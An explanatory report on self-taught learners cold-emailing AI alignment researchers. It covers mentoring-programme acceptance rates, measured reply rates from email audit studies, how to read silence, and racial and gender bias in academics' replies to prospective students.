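# Cold emails from self-taught learners to AI alignment researchers

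## What is a cold email to an alignment researcher, and why do learners send them?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Alignment researchers work in universities, companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They publish much of their work for free, including papers, code, blog posts and whole courses, so someone with a laptop and spare evenings can learn a fair amount about the subject alone.

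A cold email is an email to someone who did not ask for it and with whom the sender has had no earlier contact. An email that follows an introduction by a mutual acquaintance is not cold, and neither is an application to a researcher who has advertised for applicants. Messages sent through a conference app are a borderline case, because the sender is a stranger but the recipient has joined an event where strangers write to each other. *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* (Nanda and Jemima, 2025), which contains some of the most detailed advice in the field, is written for people attending EA Global, a conference series of the effective altruism movement where cold messages are an accepted custom. Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and hears from many newcomers. The advice may apply less well to ordinary email, where no such custom exists.

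An unaffiliated learner is someone studying alignment without a post, supervisor or place in a university, laboratory or training programme, such as a software engineer who reads alignment papers after work. The term excludes a chemistry student who does the same, because the student has a university email address and professors nearby, even if none of them knows anything about alignment.

### What the learner is missing

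Self-taught learners most obviously lack a supervisor. Supervisors give beginners a first research question, which matters because choosing a good question is one of the slowest skills to learn. They also tell beginners when to abandon a project, point them to earlier work, warn them which comparisons a sceptical reader will demand, and later write them references. Even one meeting a week can make a surprising difference.

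Self-taught learners also lack colleagues who can read their drafts and point out where they got lost. After six weeks on a project, an author can no longer see what a newcomer does not know. Online chat groups and local meetings provide some of this feedback, though most of the people a beginner meets there may be beginners too.

The hardest thing for self-taught learners to replace is a way to tell whether their work is any good. Beginners often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to recognise a bad one. They can also pick a question that the field has already abandoned. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs internally, researchers spent a productive year or so analysing tiny models trained on toy tasks such as modular arithmetic. By late 2025, at least one prominent contributor to that work was telling newcomers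 not to start there. The papers and tutorials are still online, so a learner can follow them carefully and produce a competent result with nobody nearby to tell them that few people still want it.

Language models can now explain a paper, find related work and criticise a draft, which presumably makes some of these emails unnecessary. They cannot vouch for a learner to an employer, and they are unlikely to have information about what a particular team recently tried but never published.

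### What learners ask for

The requests fall into five kinds, listed here from the least demanding to the most, with an invented example of each.

1. A factual question about a paper: "Did you compute the probe's accuracy on the last token only, or average it over the whole prompt?"
2. A judgement on a project idea: "I want to test whether your detector survives fine-tuning. Is there an obvious reason this would fail?"
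3. Comments on finished work: "I repeated your main experiment on a smaller model and found half the effect. Which part of my three-page write-up would you distrust?"
4. Career advice: "After six years as a backend engineer, should I spend my savings on a master's degree or on six months of independent research?"
5. Continuing mentorship: "Would you be willing to meet me every two weeks until the summer?"

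The order is rough. A narrow career question can take less time than comments on a forty-page draft, and a project idea can be too vague to judge. Requests further down the list require the recipient to know more about the sender. A researcher can answer the question about the last token without knowing who asked it. Useful career advice depends on the person's savings, record and temperament, and mentorship commits the researcher to future hours on a project whose quality neither side can yet judge.

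Recipients seem to sort requests by how much effort they take to answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda said there is a decent chance he will answer an email if it takes him under a minute, but that he has a fairly high bar for anything longer. This is only one researcher's account.

Real messages mix these kinds. In one of Nanda and Jemima's two model messages, an undergraduate who has replicated a published result asks which of two techniques suits a planned follow-up. In the other, a software engineer asks how to get past employers' CV screens. Both also ask for a conversation, which takes more of the recipient's time than a written answer. The undergraduate attaches a work sample, which is finished work the recipient can check, such as a replication, a code contribution or a write-up.

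Unaffiliated learners lack regular supervision more than anything else, and it is also the hardest thing on the list to get from a stranger.

### Why not apply to a programme?

Mentoring programmes exist to supply that supervision. Newcomers apply, and the programme pairs those it accepts with researchers. MATS's *summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with research groups that include Anthropic's Alignment Science team and Redwood Research. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, and offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London. *Our Vision for FIG*, by Mehta and Dawes, describes the Future Impact Group (FIG) as offering part-time research that participants can mostly do from home.

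Most applicants to these programmes do not get in. The best figures come from the programmes themselves. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down one full round of applications, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives acceptance rates by the number of projects a person applied to. FIG's figure comes from a statement by Suryansh Mehta, its co-founder and president, and no published count supports it.

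| Programme | Acceptance rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% (126 offers from 2,203 applications) | MATS's records |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 13% for people who applied to 1–2 projects, 20% for 3–5, 33% for 6–10 | SPAR |
| Pivotal | typically about 3% | Pivotal |
| FIG | under 2% | FIG's president |

Participants reported acceptance rates of 5 to 8% for MATS and about 18% for SPAR's autumn 2025 round. According to MATS records, the summer 2026 rate is near the bottom of that 5 to 8% range. SPAR's breakdown doesn't include an overall rate, so the 18% comes only from a participant, though it is compatible with the three published numbers. Pivotal gives a rate of 1 to 5% for programmes like its own.

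SPAR is, in a sense, the easy option. According to a comment in the discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it took about 300 people in one batch, roughly three times as many as MATS, and a remote, part-time programme without stipends is easier to expand. But the 33% is a person's chance of getting any place after six to ten separate applications. If we take the middle of each range and treat the applications as independent, the chance per application is about 9% for people who sent one or two and about 5% for people who sent six to ten. Demand also varies widely, with 249 applications for one SPAR project and five for another.

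It is unclear whether programmes are getting harder to get into. Mehta recalls FIG as fairly open to beginners in 2023. Others in the field think acceptance rates have stayed roughly flat for a couple of years, because programmes added places as interest grew (Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025). Even at a flat rate, a growing pool of applicants means more people are rejected each year, and those people still want a mentor.

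Learners may also prefer email because it goes directly to the researcher, even if the researcher doesn't read all of it. According to MATS records, language models did much of the early sorting of applications in summer 2026, first screening for a minimum standard and then scoring against rubrics. Mentors and their teams reviewed applicants only at the third stage, which 804 of the 2,203 reached, so nearly two in three never got as far as the researchers they hoped to work with.

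A rejected applicant also has some grounds for thinking the decision was noisy. MATS (2026) found that the contents of applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These results cover only admitted fellows, who resemble one another more than applicants do. That makes any predictor look weaker than it would across the whole pool, so the results do not show that selection was close to random.

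Rejection letters often give learners little help in making progress. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants*, a review of letters from more than 20 organisations, updated in September 2026, found that a few gave almost no feedback. Almost all encouraged people to reapply. Nearly half suggested BlueDot, which runs introductory courses and which many applicants have already tried. Another common suggestion was to publish some work. Some organisations gave much better feedback. For example, one MATS applicant who reached the third stage received long comments on a work test. People rejected at the first screen, who are likelier to be working alone, are the least likely to get that kind of help. One applicant to a skills programme was criticised in a letter for a sparse GitHub page, and observed that filling it would require the skills the programme was supposed to teach.

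### The case for writing directly

Mehta argues, despite running a programme, that applying to programmes is not enough for most newcomers. In Mehta's view, a programme's main service is to make finding a mentor orderly, which means applying takes less initiative and attracts a great many people. Writing directly to a researcher or an organisation takes more initiative, so fewer people compete, and a learner needs only one good match. Mehta recommends picking people whose work the learner could contribute to, working out a concrete way to speed that work up, such as a research proposal, and then writing to them, through a mutual contact if there is one.

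Other advocates go further. One career changer spent about seven months of 2025 mainly on applications, became discouraged, and began offering specific, unpaid help to existing projects instead. This person believes that people seldom refuse free, useful work from someone with a record of reliability. Some people who run projects agree, and say they would rather take on someone who has spent months building things than someone who has spent them polishing applications.

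All of this advice comes from experience, and its weakest claim is that direct contact is less crowded. Programmes count their applications, but nobody publishes a count of emails, and well-known researchers report receiving a great many. The routes also overlap, since Nanda, in *About Me*, names MATS as the main way to get mentoring, and some researchers refer people who email them to a programme. An offer from MATS brings months of supervision, while a friendly reply may contain only two sentences and a link.

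The argument from cost is better. One applicant who kept track of the hours spent 22 on a MATS application and its tests, without getting an offer, and 9 on SPAR. A short email takes far less than that. An email with a replication attached can take weeks, but the replication keeps its value if nobody answers, because the learner can publish it and use it in the next application. A successful email may help with that application too. MATS found that references from people at AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection, and an unaffiliated learner has few other ways to get one. (The people who can obtain such references may also be stronger applicants to begin with, so the reference itself may account for only part of the association.)

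The advocates acknowledge the drawbacks, starting with money. MATS offers $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 round, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. A researcher who agrees to help a stranger usually offers none of these. When the career changer published the advice to volunteer, readers with children, student loans or no family support objected that they could not afford to work unpaid, and several suggested volunteering a few hours a week alongside a paid job instead. SPAR and other unpaid programmes share this drawback, so it counts against email mainly in comparison with funded fellowships.

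Learners outside a programme also lack structure. A programme sets dates, arranges regular meetings and puts participants in contact with others doing similar work. Someone who finds a mentor by email has to arrange the dates and meetings themselves or go without, and still has no colleagues to read drafts.

Mehta warns learners to expect a low success rate from the start and not to read much into early rejections. No published study appears to have measured how often alignment researchers reply to emails from strangers.

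## How often do researchers reply, and what does silence mean?

The reply rate is the share of emails that get an answer written by a person, excluding automatic replies such as holiday notices. There is no measured rate for alignment researchers, so learners have to estimate it from studies of other people, which found rates from about 2% to 67%. The range is wide because the studies differ in almost everything, including who sent the emails, what they asked for and how long they waited.

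### The nearest figures

Professors have the highest reply rates. For *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed 6,548 professors at American universities, posing as prospective doctoral students who wanted a ten-minute meeting. Goldsmith, MacKenzie and Wynter ran a similar test in Australia for *Racial Bias in Academia* (2024). Both are audit experiments, in which researchers send near-identical requests from invented senders and randomly vary one trait, such as the name. In China, Jingjing Zeng and Xiaoran Luo sent 308 student enquiries to academics with recent papers and got 105 replies, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics far more likely to reply to elite university students* (2025).

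Two other studies of academics found response rates near 10%. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent 18,000 emails in which fictitious PhD students asked authors for a copy of a paper (*Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*). Berger, Doerrenberg and colleagues (2023) had two real master's students ask German-speaking economists to rate journals in an online survey (*Gender Discrimination against Pre-PhD Students*).

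Many alignment researchers work at companies and nonprofits, so studies of people outside universities matter too. For *Informed Choices*, Gallen and Wasserman (2026) recruited real college students to ask working professionals about their careers through a networking site. The final sample was 7,367 professionals in finance, law, management consulting and data science. The students said they were not looking for a job.

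Two outreach efforts by people who work on AI safety offer a comparison, though neither involved a learner asking for help. Arkose, a nonprofit that has since closed, wrote to between 200 and 500 machine-learning professionals a week to invite them to a call about AI safety. Before founding it, Vael Gates emailed researchers sampled from NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and offered to pay them for an interview.

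| Recipients | Request | Year and, where known, waiting time | Reply rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US professors | Ten-minute meeting with a prospective doctoral student | 2010; 7 days | 67% | Milkman and colleagues |
| Australian academics | Meeting about doctoral study | 2017; 24 hours | 43.1% | Goldsmith and colleagues |
| Chinese academics | Student's enquiry | Published 2025 | 34% | Times Higher Education |
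| US professionals | Career question | 2020; 21 days | 12% | Gallen and Wasserman |
| German-speaking economists | Online survey | Published 2023 | 11% (opened the survey link) | Berger and colleagues |
| Authors of paywalled papers | Copy of the paper | Published 2025 | 10.4% | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Machine-learning researchers | Paid interview | 2022 | Usually under 5% | Gates, from memory |
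| Machine-learning professionals | Call about AI safety | 2023–2025 | 2.3% | Arkose |
| People one researcher chose to write to | Questions and project ideas | Over a career | About 10% early on, 25% later | Self-report |

The last row comes from a researcher who urges others to send more cold emails. It is one person's estimate, but unlike most of the experiments, it describes the kind of email this report is about. The rate rose as the sender became better established, so the 10% figure is the relevant one for a beginner.

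Gallen and Wasserman also cite response rates from other studies. Venture capitalists answered 6.5% of pitch emails, and politicians answered 26% of emails asking for career advice. Even on LinkedIn, only 21% of messages to existing contacts got a response.

### Why the figures differ

The size of the request explains very little of the difference in reply rates across these studies. Attaching a PDF takes a minute, and about one author in ten did it when asked, but two professors in three answered a stranger who wanted ten minutes of their time. A likely reason is that finding doctoral students is part of a professor's job, while sending papers to strangers is a favour. The American emails also had a deadline, since the supposed student would be on campus either that day or the following Monday.

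This makes the 67% a poor guide for an unaffiliated learner, because a researcher at a company has no doctoral places to fill and a learner who wants comments on a replication isn't applying for one.

The wording of a request may matter more when the recipients are similar. In Gallen and Wasserman's experiment, 10% of professionals answered a broad question about the pros and cons of their field, compared with 14% for a specific question about work/life balance and 15% for one about competitive culture. Both specific questions invited a yes or no, so people may have answered because they could do it quickly. That would fit Nanda's account of answering emails that take under a minute.

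The sender's apparent affiliation also affects the chance of a reply. In the Chinese experiment, the reply rate was 40% for supposed students at the top two universities and 28% for those at a university ranked around 200th. But affiliation can't be essential, because the American emails got replies without naming a university or employer.

Some emails may go unanswered because the recipient never sees them. Goldsmith and colleagues sent 7,240 emails at about one per second, after IT specialists warned them that spam filters would probably catch some. Within a day, academics at one university noticed that several of them had received the same text, and the team stopped the experiment early. A learner writing to one person from an ordinary account probably avoids some of these problems, so mass experiments may understate the reply rate a careful individual can expect.

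The reply rate also depends on whether researchers count emails sent, delivered or opened. Besides the requests for papers, Ibrahim and colleagues sent 16,000 requests for data to authors who had promised to share it on request. Mail servers delivered 13,503 of these, recipients opened 6,981, and 1,813 people wrote back. The reply rate was 11.3% of emails sent, 13.4% of emails delivered or 26.0% of emails opened. Someone who sends 20 such requests should expect about two replies, not the five they might expect after reading that a quarter of researchers answer.

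Most professors who reply do so quickly, so waiting time matters less than it first appears. Still, the Australian figure covers only one day and would presumably have risen with more time.

These studies can't show whether academics have become less responsive since 2010, because the requests also changed over that time. A newer experiment might help. Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and Scholz (2026), in *Discrimination against Pre-PhD Students*, registered a plan to email professors and postdoctoral researchers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in June 2026. Some of the emails mention an interest in future research and others don't. The registration predates any results.

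Highly cited researchers seem slightly less likely to reply. A researcher with an h-index of 30 has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. In the requests for papers, each additional h-index point was associated with 0.8% lower odds of a reply, where the odds are the chance of a reply divided by the chance of none. If that pattern holds over 50 points, a researcher who would otherwise answer 10% of such emails would answer about 7%. The effect was smaller for data requests, at 0.3% per point. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that highly cited people may get more email or have less time.

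Response rates can depend on who is contacted, even when the sender and the request stay much the same. In an appeal for funding, Arkose reported that its response rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after it changed directors. It gave two main reasons. It had ranked its contacts in late 2023 and was now reaching people who seemed less likely to be interested. The new director also worked on British time, so Americans could only book calls in their morning. Arkose mostly wrote to people who were new to AI safety, whereas a learner can write to someone about that person's own work. I expect this to help a lot, though no experiment has tested it on alignment researchers.

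A learner who writes individually to well-chosen alignment researchers might plan on a reply rate between 5% and 25%. This range is a rough guess, because the low end comes from Gates's recollection and the high end from the established researcher's estimate.

### Sending more than one email

Low rates are less discouraging for someone who writes to several people. If each email has probability p of getting a reply, it has probability 1 − p of getting none. If the outcomes are independent, all n emails go unanswered with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one reply is

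1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Reply rate (p) | 5 emails | 10 emails | 20 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |

To have a 90% chance of at least one reply, a sender needs about 45 emails if 5% get replies, 22 if 10% do, and 8 or 9 if 25% do. Raising the reply rate from 5% to 10% saves more than 20 emails, which is a decent reason to spend longer on each one. A reply may be only a polite refusal or a link, so the chance of finding a mentor is lower than the numbers in the table.

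The formula overestimates the chance of a reply when the sender uses the same text every time. If that text is confusing, it confuses all ten recipients, and their silences have a common cause.

Suppose a learner thinks a draft is equally likely to be good or bad. A good draft gets a reply 19% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time (invented numbers), so the average reply rate is 10%. Ten good emails have an 88% chance of getting at least one reply, and ten bad ones have just under a 10% chance. The average of the two is 49%, well below the 65% in the table.

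After ten unanswered emails, the chance that this draft is bad rises from 50% to about 88%, and sending it to ten more people would mostly waste their time and the learner's. It makes more sense to send a few emails, ask someone to criticise the text if nobody answers, and revise it before writing to anyone else. Writing a separate email to each person also helps, because a mistake in one may not be repeated in the next.

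### What a learner can infer from silence

Many emails that get no reply are never opened, though their senders often conclude that their work was not good enough. Of the 14,187 data requests that got no reply from a person, about 18% never arrived, 46% arrived but had no recorded opening, and 36% were opened.

These shares are approximate. Tracking tends to miss readers whose mail programs block images, so recipients probably opened more emails than were counted. Some people will also have decided not to open the message based on the sender's name and subject line, without judging the work itself.

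Researchers who reply rarely refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 88.9% of replies to the paper requests granted access, and 94.5% of replies to the data requests were positive. In Australia, 83% of the replies either agreed to a meeting or asked for more information. Most people who don't want to help apparently don't answer, so the sender can't tell whether silence means a refusal or an unread email.

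Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a silence should change a learner's mind. Suppose that strong emails get a reply 40% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time. These rates are invented, and they are generous to the idea that quality decides the outcome. The learner starts by giving the email a 50% chance of being strong. Silence has probability 0.6 if the email is strong and 0.9 if it is weak, so

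P(strong | silence) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40.

One unanswered email lowers the probability from 50% to 40%, while a reply would raise it to 80%. Silence is less informative because it is common for both kinds of email.

Silence is even weaker evidence if reply rates are closer to those in the experiments. If strong emails get a reply 12% of the time and weak ones 4%, a single silence lowers the probability that the email is strong from 50% to about 48%. Five silences in a row lower it to 39%, compared with 12% under the earlier, higher rates.

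So far this concerns only the quality of the email, and a capable person can write a bad one. Suppose that 70% of capable learners and 30% of less capable ones write strong emails, and that strong emails again get a reply 40% of the time and weak ones 10%. Capable learners then get a reply 31% of the time and the others 19%. If someone starts with a 50% chance of being capable, one silence lowers it to 46%, which is too small a change to justify giving up on alignment research.

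A long run of silence still matters, mainly as a reason to change the email or write to different researchers. A learner needs someone to read the work to find out whether it is any good.

### Reply times and following up

Professors who reply tend to do so quickly. In the American experiment, 95% of the replies came within 48 hours and only 0.4% on the seventh and last day. For every 1,000 emails, about 637 replies came in the first two days and about 33 more by the end of the week. A sender still waiting after two days therefore had about a one in eleven chance of hearing back that week. The deadline in the emails probably sped up the replies.

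Working professionals took longer to reply. Gallen and Wasserman report receiving the vast majority of replies within two weeks, on a site where people may not check their messages every day. Nobody has published comparable times for alignment researchers, but waiting a week or two before writing again seems reasonable.

There is little evidence on how much a follow-up helps. The networking site automatically reminded professionals who had not answered after a few days, so the 12% includes any effect of the reminder. That effect can't be measured separately because there was no comparison group without reminders.

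People seem to tolerate follow-ups. The MIT Comm Lab, which advises students on communication, published a survey of 24 people, mostly graduate students and early-career staff, recruited through an aerospace contact's LinkedIn network. Everyone who answered the question about follow-ups approved of them. Most of the early-career staff recommended sending only one, while graduate students and managers were happy with more. The post advertising the survey had over 6,400 impressions, and the few who responded are probably friendlier to unsolicited requests than those who saw it and didn't respond.

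The best argument for one follow-up is that many recipients never open the first email, or open it at a bad moment and forget. The researcher whose reply rate rose from 10% to 25% believes that people who ignore a cold email soon forget it, and hold it against the sender only if the email was obnoxious or the sender gets angry about the silence. If that is right, a short, polite second email carries little risk.

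Replies become far more common once two people have spoken. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that Gates wrote again to 86 of the AI researchers who had taken part, five or six months after their interviews, and 82 of them answered either that email or a reminder. These researchers were not typical, since they had already agreed to talk to a stranger, but their 95% reply rate is still far above the under 5% who usually answered the first email.

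## Which prospective students do professors answer?

The 67% reply rate among American professors is an average over 20 invented students, and professors answered some of those students more often than others. The evidence on who gets a reply comes from audit experiments on university staff, not on alignment researchers.

### The American experiment

Milkman and colleagues identified 6,300 doctoral programmes, with about 200,000 academics, at 259 ranked universities on the US mainland. In April 2010 they emailed one professor from each programme. A pilot the month before had included another 248 professors, bringing the total to 6,548. The team included extra minority professors to test whether professors favour students of their own race, and weighted the averages to correct for the overrepresentation.

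The supposed student planned to apply for a doctorate that autumn and wanted ten minutes to talk about the professor's research and ways to get involved in it. The student offered to meet at any time, because the meeting was the top priority of the campus visit. In half the emails the visit was that same day, and in the other half it was the following Monday. The emails differed only in the date, the professor's surname and the sender's name.

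To choose the names, the team asked 38 people with postgraduate degrees to guess the gender or race suggested by each of 90 names. They kept the 20 that people recognised most reliably, with two men and two women in each of five groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Indian and Chinese. The white students included Brad Anderson and Claire Smith, and the Black students included Lamar Washington and Keisha Thomas. On average, 97% of guesses about race and 98% about gender matched what the team intended. The least reliably recognised name was Ling Wong, which only 78% identified as a woman's.

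Professors had almost no other information about the students. In an earlier working paper, *Heterogeneity in Discrimination?*, Milkman, Akinola and Chugh explain that they bought a domain name for the students' addresses and checked that spam filters would let the emails through. A professor who searched online for the student or the domain would have learned nothing more. A recipient has similarly little information about an unaffiliated learner with no website or publications.

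### Meetings today and meetings next week

The date of the meeting made a large difference, as Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2012) had predicted in *Temporal Distance and Discrimination*. They argued that people deciding about a distant event think mostly about whether it is worthwhile, which leaves more room for stereotypes about who makes a promising student. A meeting today raises more practical questions, such as whether the professor is free.

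*Temporal Distance and Discrimination* found that white men got access to professors 26% more often than women and minorities did when the requested meeting was for the next week. The 26% is relative: if 50% of the other students got access, 63% of white men would. The study found no such preference for same-day meetings.

Asking to meet today rather than next week closed the gap mainly because white men got fewer replies. In the team's 2015 analysis, their chance of a reply fell by about 5.5 percentage points, while everyone else's rose by only about 2. This doesn't show that asking for a same-day meeting is a good way to get more replies.

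The timing effect is also better established than the explanation for it, since the researchers did not ask professors how they decided.

### Differences between fields

The gaps in the table are for requests to meet the following week. Each gap is professors' reply rate to white men minus their reply rate to all other students combined, in percentage points, after statistical adjustments. Salaries are national averages for nine months' work, from a 2004 survey.

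| Field | Professors emailed | Lead for white men (points) | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 265 | 25.3 | $63,651 |
| Education | 441 | 19.2 | $45,897 |
| Human services | 188 | 17.3 | $49,257 |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,125 | 11.2 | $71,107 |
| Health sciences | 343 | 10.6 | $69,222 |
| Life sciences | 1,051 | 10.5 | $70,123 |
| Natural sciences and mathematics | 850 | 7.9 | $60,245 |
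| Social sciences | 1,379 | 7.9 | $52,889 |
| Humanities | 668 | 7.9 | $46,375 |
| Fine arts | 209 | −6.6 | $38,023 |

Business professors ignored women and minorities at 2.2 times the rate at which they ignored white men. Fine arts professors favored women and minorities instead, but the evidence for the fine arts and the humanities is weaker. The estimated gap in the health sciences is so imprecise that the true gap could easily be zero.

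Engineering and computer science is the closest field to alignment research. Its gap has a rough 95% interval of about 4 to 19 points, compared with 4 to 12 for the natural sciences and mathematics, so the two fields may not differ. The size of the gap in business is also uncertain, with an interval of about 11 to 40 points.

The combined figure for engineering and computer science also averages over large differences between groups. Indian and Chinese men did worst, about 18 and 17 points behind white men. Chinese, Indian and Black women were each about 14 points behind, and Black and Hispanic men about 10. White women were 5 points behind and Hispanic women 3, but either gap could be due to chance. The emails were split across ten groups and two meeting dates, so each estimate rests on only about 55 next-week emails on average, and the order of the groups is not very reliable.

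On average, bias disappeared from same-day requests. The table can't show whether this was also true in business, where bias was largest, because the analysis applies the same adjustment for same-day requests to all ten fields.

### Pay, private universities and shared race

Milkman and colleagues expected more bias in better-paid fields, partly because earlier studies had linked money to less generous behaviour. To test this, they split the ten fields into 89 narrower ones, with average salaries from about $30,000 in dance to $119,000 in medicine. For each extra $10,000 in a field's average salary, the odds of a reply to women and minorities were 16% lower. A student in one of these groups with a 65% chance of a reply would have a 61% chance in a field that paid $10,000 more. White men's chances did not change with pay.

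However, a field's pay is a weak predictor of its gap. Education pays less than most fields in the table but has the second-largest gap, while engineering and computer science pays the most and ranks in the middle.

The gap was 11.0 points at private universities and 3.6 at public ones. Private universities also pay more, but the team could not rule out other differences, such as the people they attract or their policies. The gap did not vary with a university's national ranking.

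The researchers in this study used average salaries for whole fields and did not know what each professor earned. It would therefore be a big extrapolation to infer that bias is worse at some AI companies because they pay far more than any university.

Sharing a race or gender with the professor rarely helped. Women got no clear benefit from writing to women, and Black, Hispanic and Indian students did not do significantly better with professors of their own group. Chinese students were the exception, gaining about 9 points when they wrote to Chinese professors. Professors in fields and universities with more women and minorities were no fairer overall to students from those groups. On this evidence, an unaffiliated learner has little reason to pick recipients by race or gender.

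### Bias that the sender can't see

Almost every professor who replied offered some help or guidance, and they treated the different groups of students alike. The whole gap between groups came from unanswered emails.

The bias is very hard for an individual to notice. Suppose professors answer one student 68% of the time and another 57%, roughly the gap in engineering and computer science. Each student would need to send about 300 emails for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone who writes to ten researchers and hears from none cannot tell whether their name played a part.

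A missing reply can hurt an outsider more than it hurts someone with contacts. Milkman told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that breaking into many industries takes inside information, so applicants who get encouragement and mentoring have a huge advantage. The remark was about applicants in general, but it fits self-taught learners fairly well.

### The Australian experiment

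Goldsmith and colleagues ran a modified version in June 2017. They emailed everyone ranked senior lecturer or above on the main campuses of eight leading research universities. They used ten names, one male and one female for each of five groups: white, Chinese, South Asian, Arab and Indigenous Australian. The supposed student wrote in fluent English from a University of Sydney address, mentioned a recently completed honours degree, and claimed to be on campus for only a few days.

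They also counted each reply as positive if the academic agreed to a meeting or asked for more information, and as negative if the academic declined.

Of the 6,928 emails that remained after some people withdrew, 43.1% got a reply and 35.6% got a positive one. Emails from white names got replies 7 percentage points more often than the others, and positive replies 9 points more often. Two of the ten names were white, so these figures imply positive reply rates of about 43% for white names and 34% for the others, a ratio of about 1.27. This is close to the American result for next-week meetings, although that result compares white men with everyone else.

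The gap in positive replies was larger because academics also declined meetings with non-white students more often. This differs from the American experiment, in which the bias ended once a professor decided to reply.

There was little evidence of bias against women. Female names did slightly better than male ones, by 3 points for replies and about 2 for positive replies.

The paper charts the reply rates for the ten names but doesn't list them in its text. Two of the researchers gave some of the gaps in an article for The Conversation, republished by Scroll.in as *Melissa or Rahul*. Melissa Smith's positive reply rate was 12 points higher than Rahul Kumar's, 9 higher than Omar al-Haddad's and 6 higher than Grace Chen Jinyan's. In the paper's conclusion, Omar al-Haddad has the largest gap instead. The discrepancy matters little, because each name went to only about 700 academics, so a 3-point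 difference between two names could easily be chance. The paper also reports especially strong bias against the male Indigenous name.

The ranking of fields was quite different from the American one. Business, commerce and economics had one of the smallest racial gaps in positive replies, at 5 points, so the evidence that business is unusually biased now looks weaker. Law had the largest gap, at 17 points. In engineering and computing, white names got positive replies 42% of the time and other names 33%. Both experiments found a gap of around 10 points in the field closest to alignment, though they measured slightly different things.

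Full professors showed more racial bias than less senior academics. Melissa's lead over Rahul was 14.7 among full professors and 10.5 among senior lecturers and associate professors. The article gives these figures as percentages, but they fit the overall figure of 12 only if they are percentage points. Non-white academics showed no bias against non-white students, but they made up only 16% of the sample.

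The team had planned to wait a week for replies, but stopping early seems to have had little effect on the results. The main results were much the same after 6 and 12 hours, before anyone had raised the alarm, and when the team left out the university where academics had spotted the identical texts. Another university's spam filter seems to have blocked most of the emails, since academics there answered only 40 of 922. Reply rates at the other seven universities ranged from 48% to 54%, which is probably a better guide to how academics treat an email that reaches them.

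### A German-language trial without results

The trial that Doerrenberg and colleagues registered for June 2026 is closer in one respect to what unaffiliated learners do, because it varies what senders say about their future plans. Eighteen real master's students, nine men and nine women, were to email 4,472 business and economics researchers. Each student would tell half of their recipients that they were interested in doing a PhD and not mention it to the rest.

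The trial's emails invite researchers to take a survey on how AI is changing which skills matter. The main outcome is whether they open the link, and the trial won't measure replies. A second outcome is how many of up to 117 questions they answer, which gives some idea of how much effort researchers will make for a student.

The result on PhD interest should be easier to interpret than the result on gender. Each student sends both versions of the email, so differences between students can't explain the effect of mentioning a PhD. The gender comparison uses nine men and nine women, who may differ in other ways that recipients can infer from their names.

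If mentioning a PhD raises participation, that would be modest evidence that it helps to tell recipients about serious research plans. Researchers might still respond differently to someone who wants to enter the field without a PhD.

### What the names tell a recipient

As Milkman and colleagues acknowledge, a name may suggest a person's social class, birthplace or command of English as well as their race and gender. The Chinese names in their experiment had no English first names, although many Chinese students in America use one. Some professors may have pictured an applicant from abroad and worried about language or qualifications. Others may have disliked the idea of a Chinese student, or reacted to the name without realizing it. The experiment can't separate these motives.

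In a later experiment from Kansas, a Chinese student's emails used either a Chinese first name or an Anglicised one, according to Gelman (2014), a Columbia University statistician who received an email from "Alex".

The Australian results suggest that doubts about nationality or language don't fully explain the gap in replies. Every student in those emails had an Australian degree, a local university address and good English, yet students with white names still got clearly more replies. Recipients could still have made assumptions about the students' earlier schooling or need for funding, so the results don't establish a single explanation.

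Milkman and colleagues suggest that people who are more likely to face bias may benefit from giving more detail about themselves and removing doubts about whether they are genuine. They cite earlier research in which Black candidates faced more bias when their qualifications were ambiguous than when they were clearly strong or clearly weak. For an unaffiliated learner, the obvious way to follow this advice would be to include a work sample. The advice is sensible, but the American experiment could not test it because it used the same bare email for every student, and the extra details in the Australian emails did not remove the gap.

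### Do the results apply to self-taught learners?

The invented students in both experiments wanted to discuss doctoral study, which may lead a professor to think hard about who would make a good student. A learner who wants to know whether a probe used the last token is asking much less of the professor.

If the explanation for the timing effect is right, researchers should show more bias when responding to requests for continuing mentorship, which are about a distant and uncertain future, than when responding to questions they can answer on the spot. No experiment has compared the two. Ibrahim and colleagues found racial bias in responses to requests for papers, which is some evidence that the bias isn't confined to prospective students.

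The 11-point gap also can't carry over directly, because a reply rate of 10% can't fall by 11 points. A ratio is easier to transfer. If white men get replies 10% of the time and the American ratio of 1.26 applies, everyone else would get replies about 8% of the time. They would then need about 28 emails instead of 22 for a 90% chance of at least one reply. That is a real disadvantage, though smaller than the difference a better email could make. The ratio might be larger or smaller among people who reply to few strangers.

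The American experiment, with data from 2010, found some bias against white women, mainly at private universities and in the natural sciences. The Australian experiment, with data from 2017, found no bias against women in general. The experiments also differed in country, wording and timing, so they can't show whether attitudes changed in those seven years.

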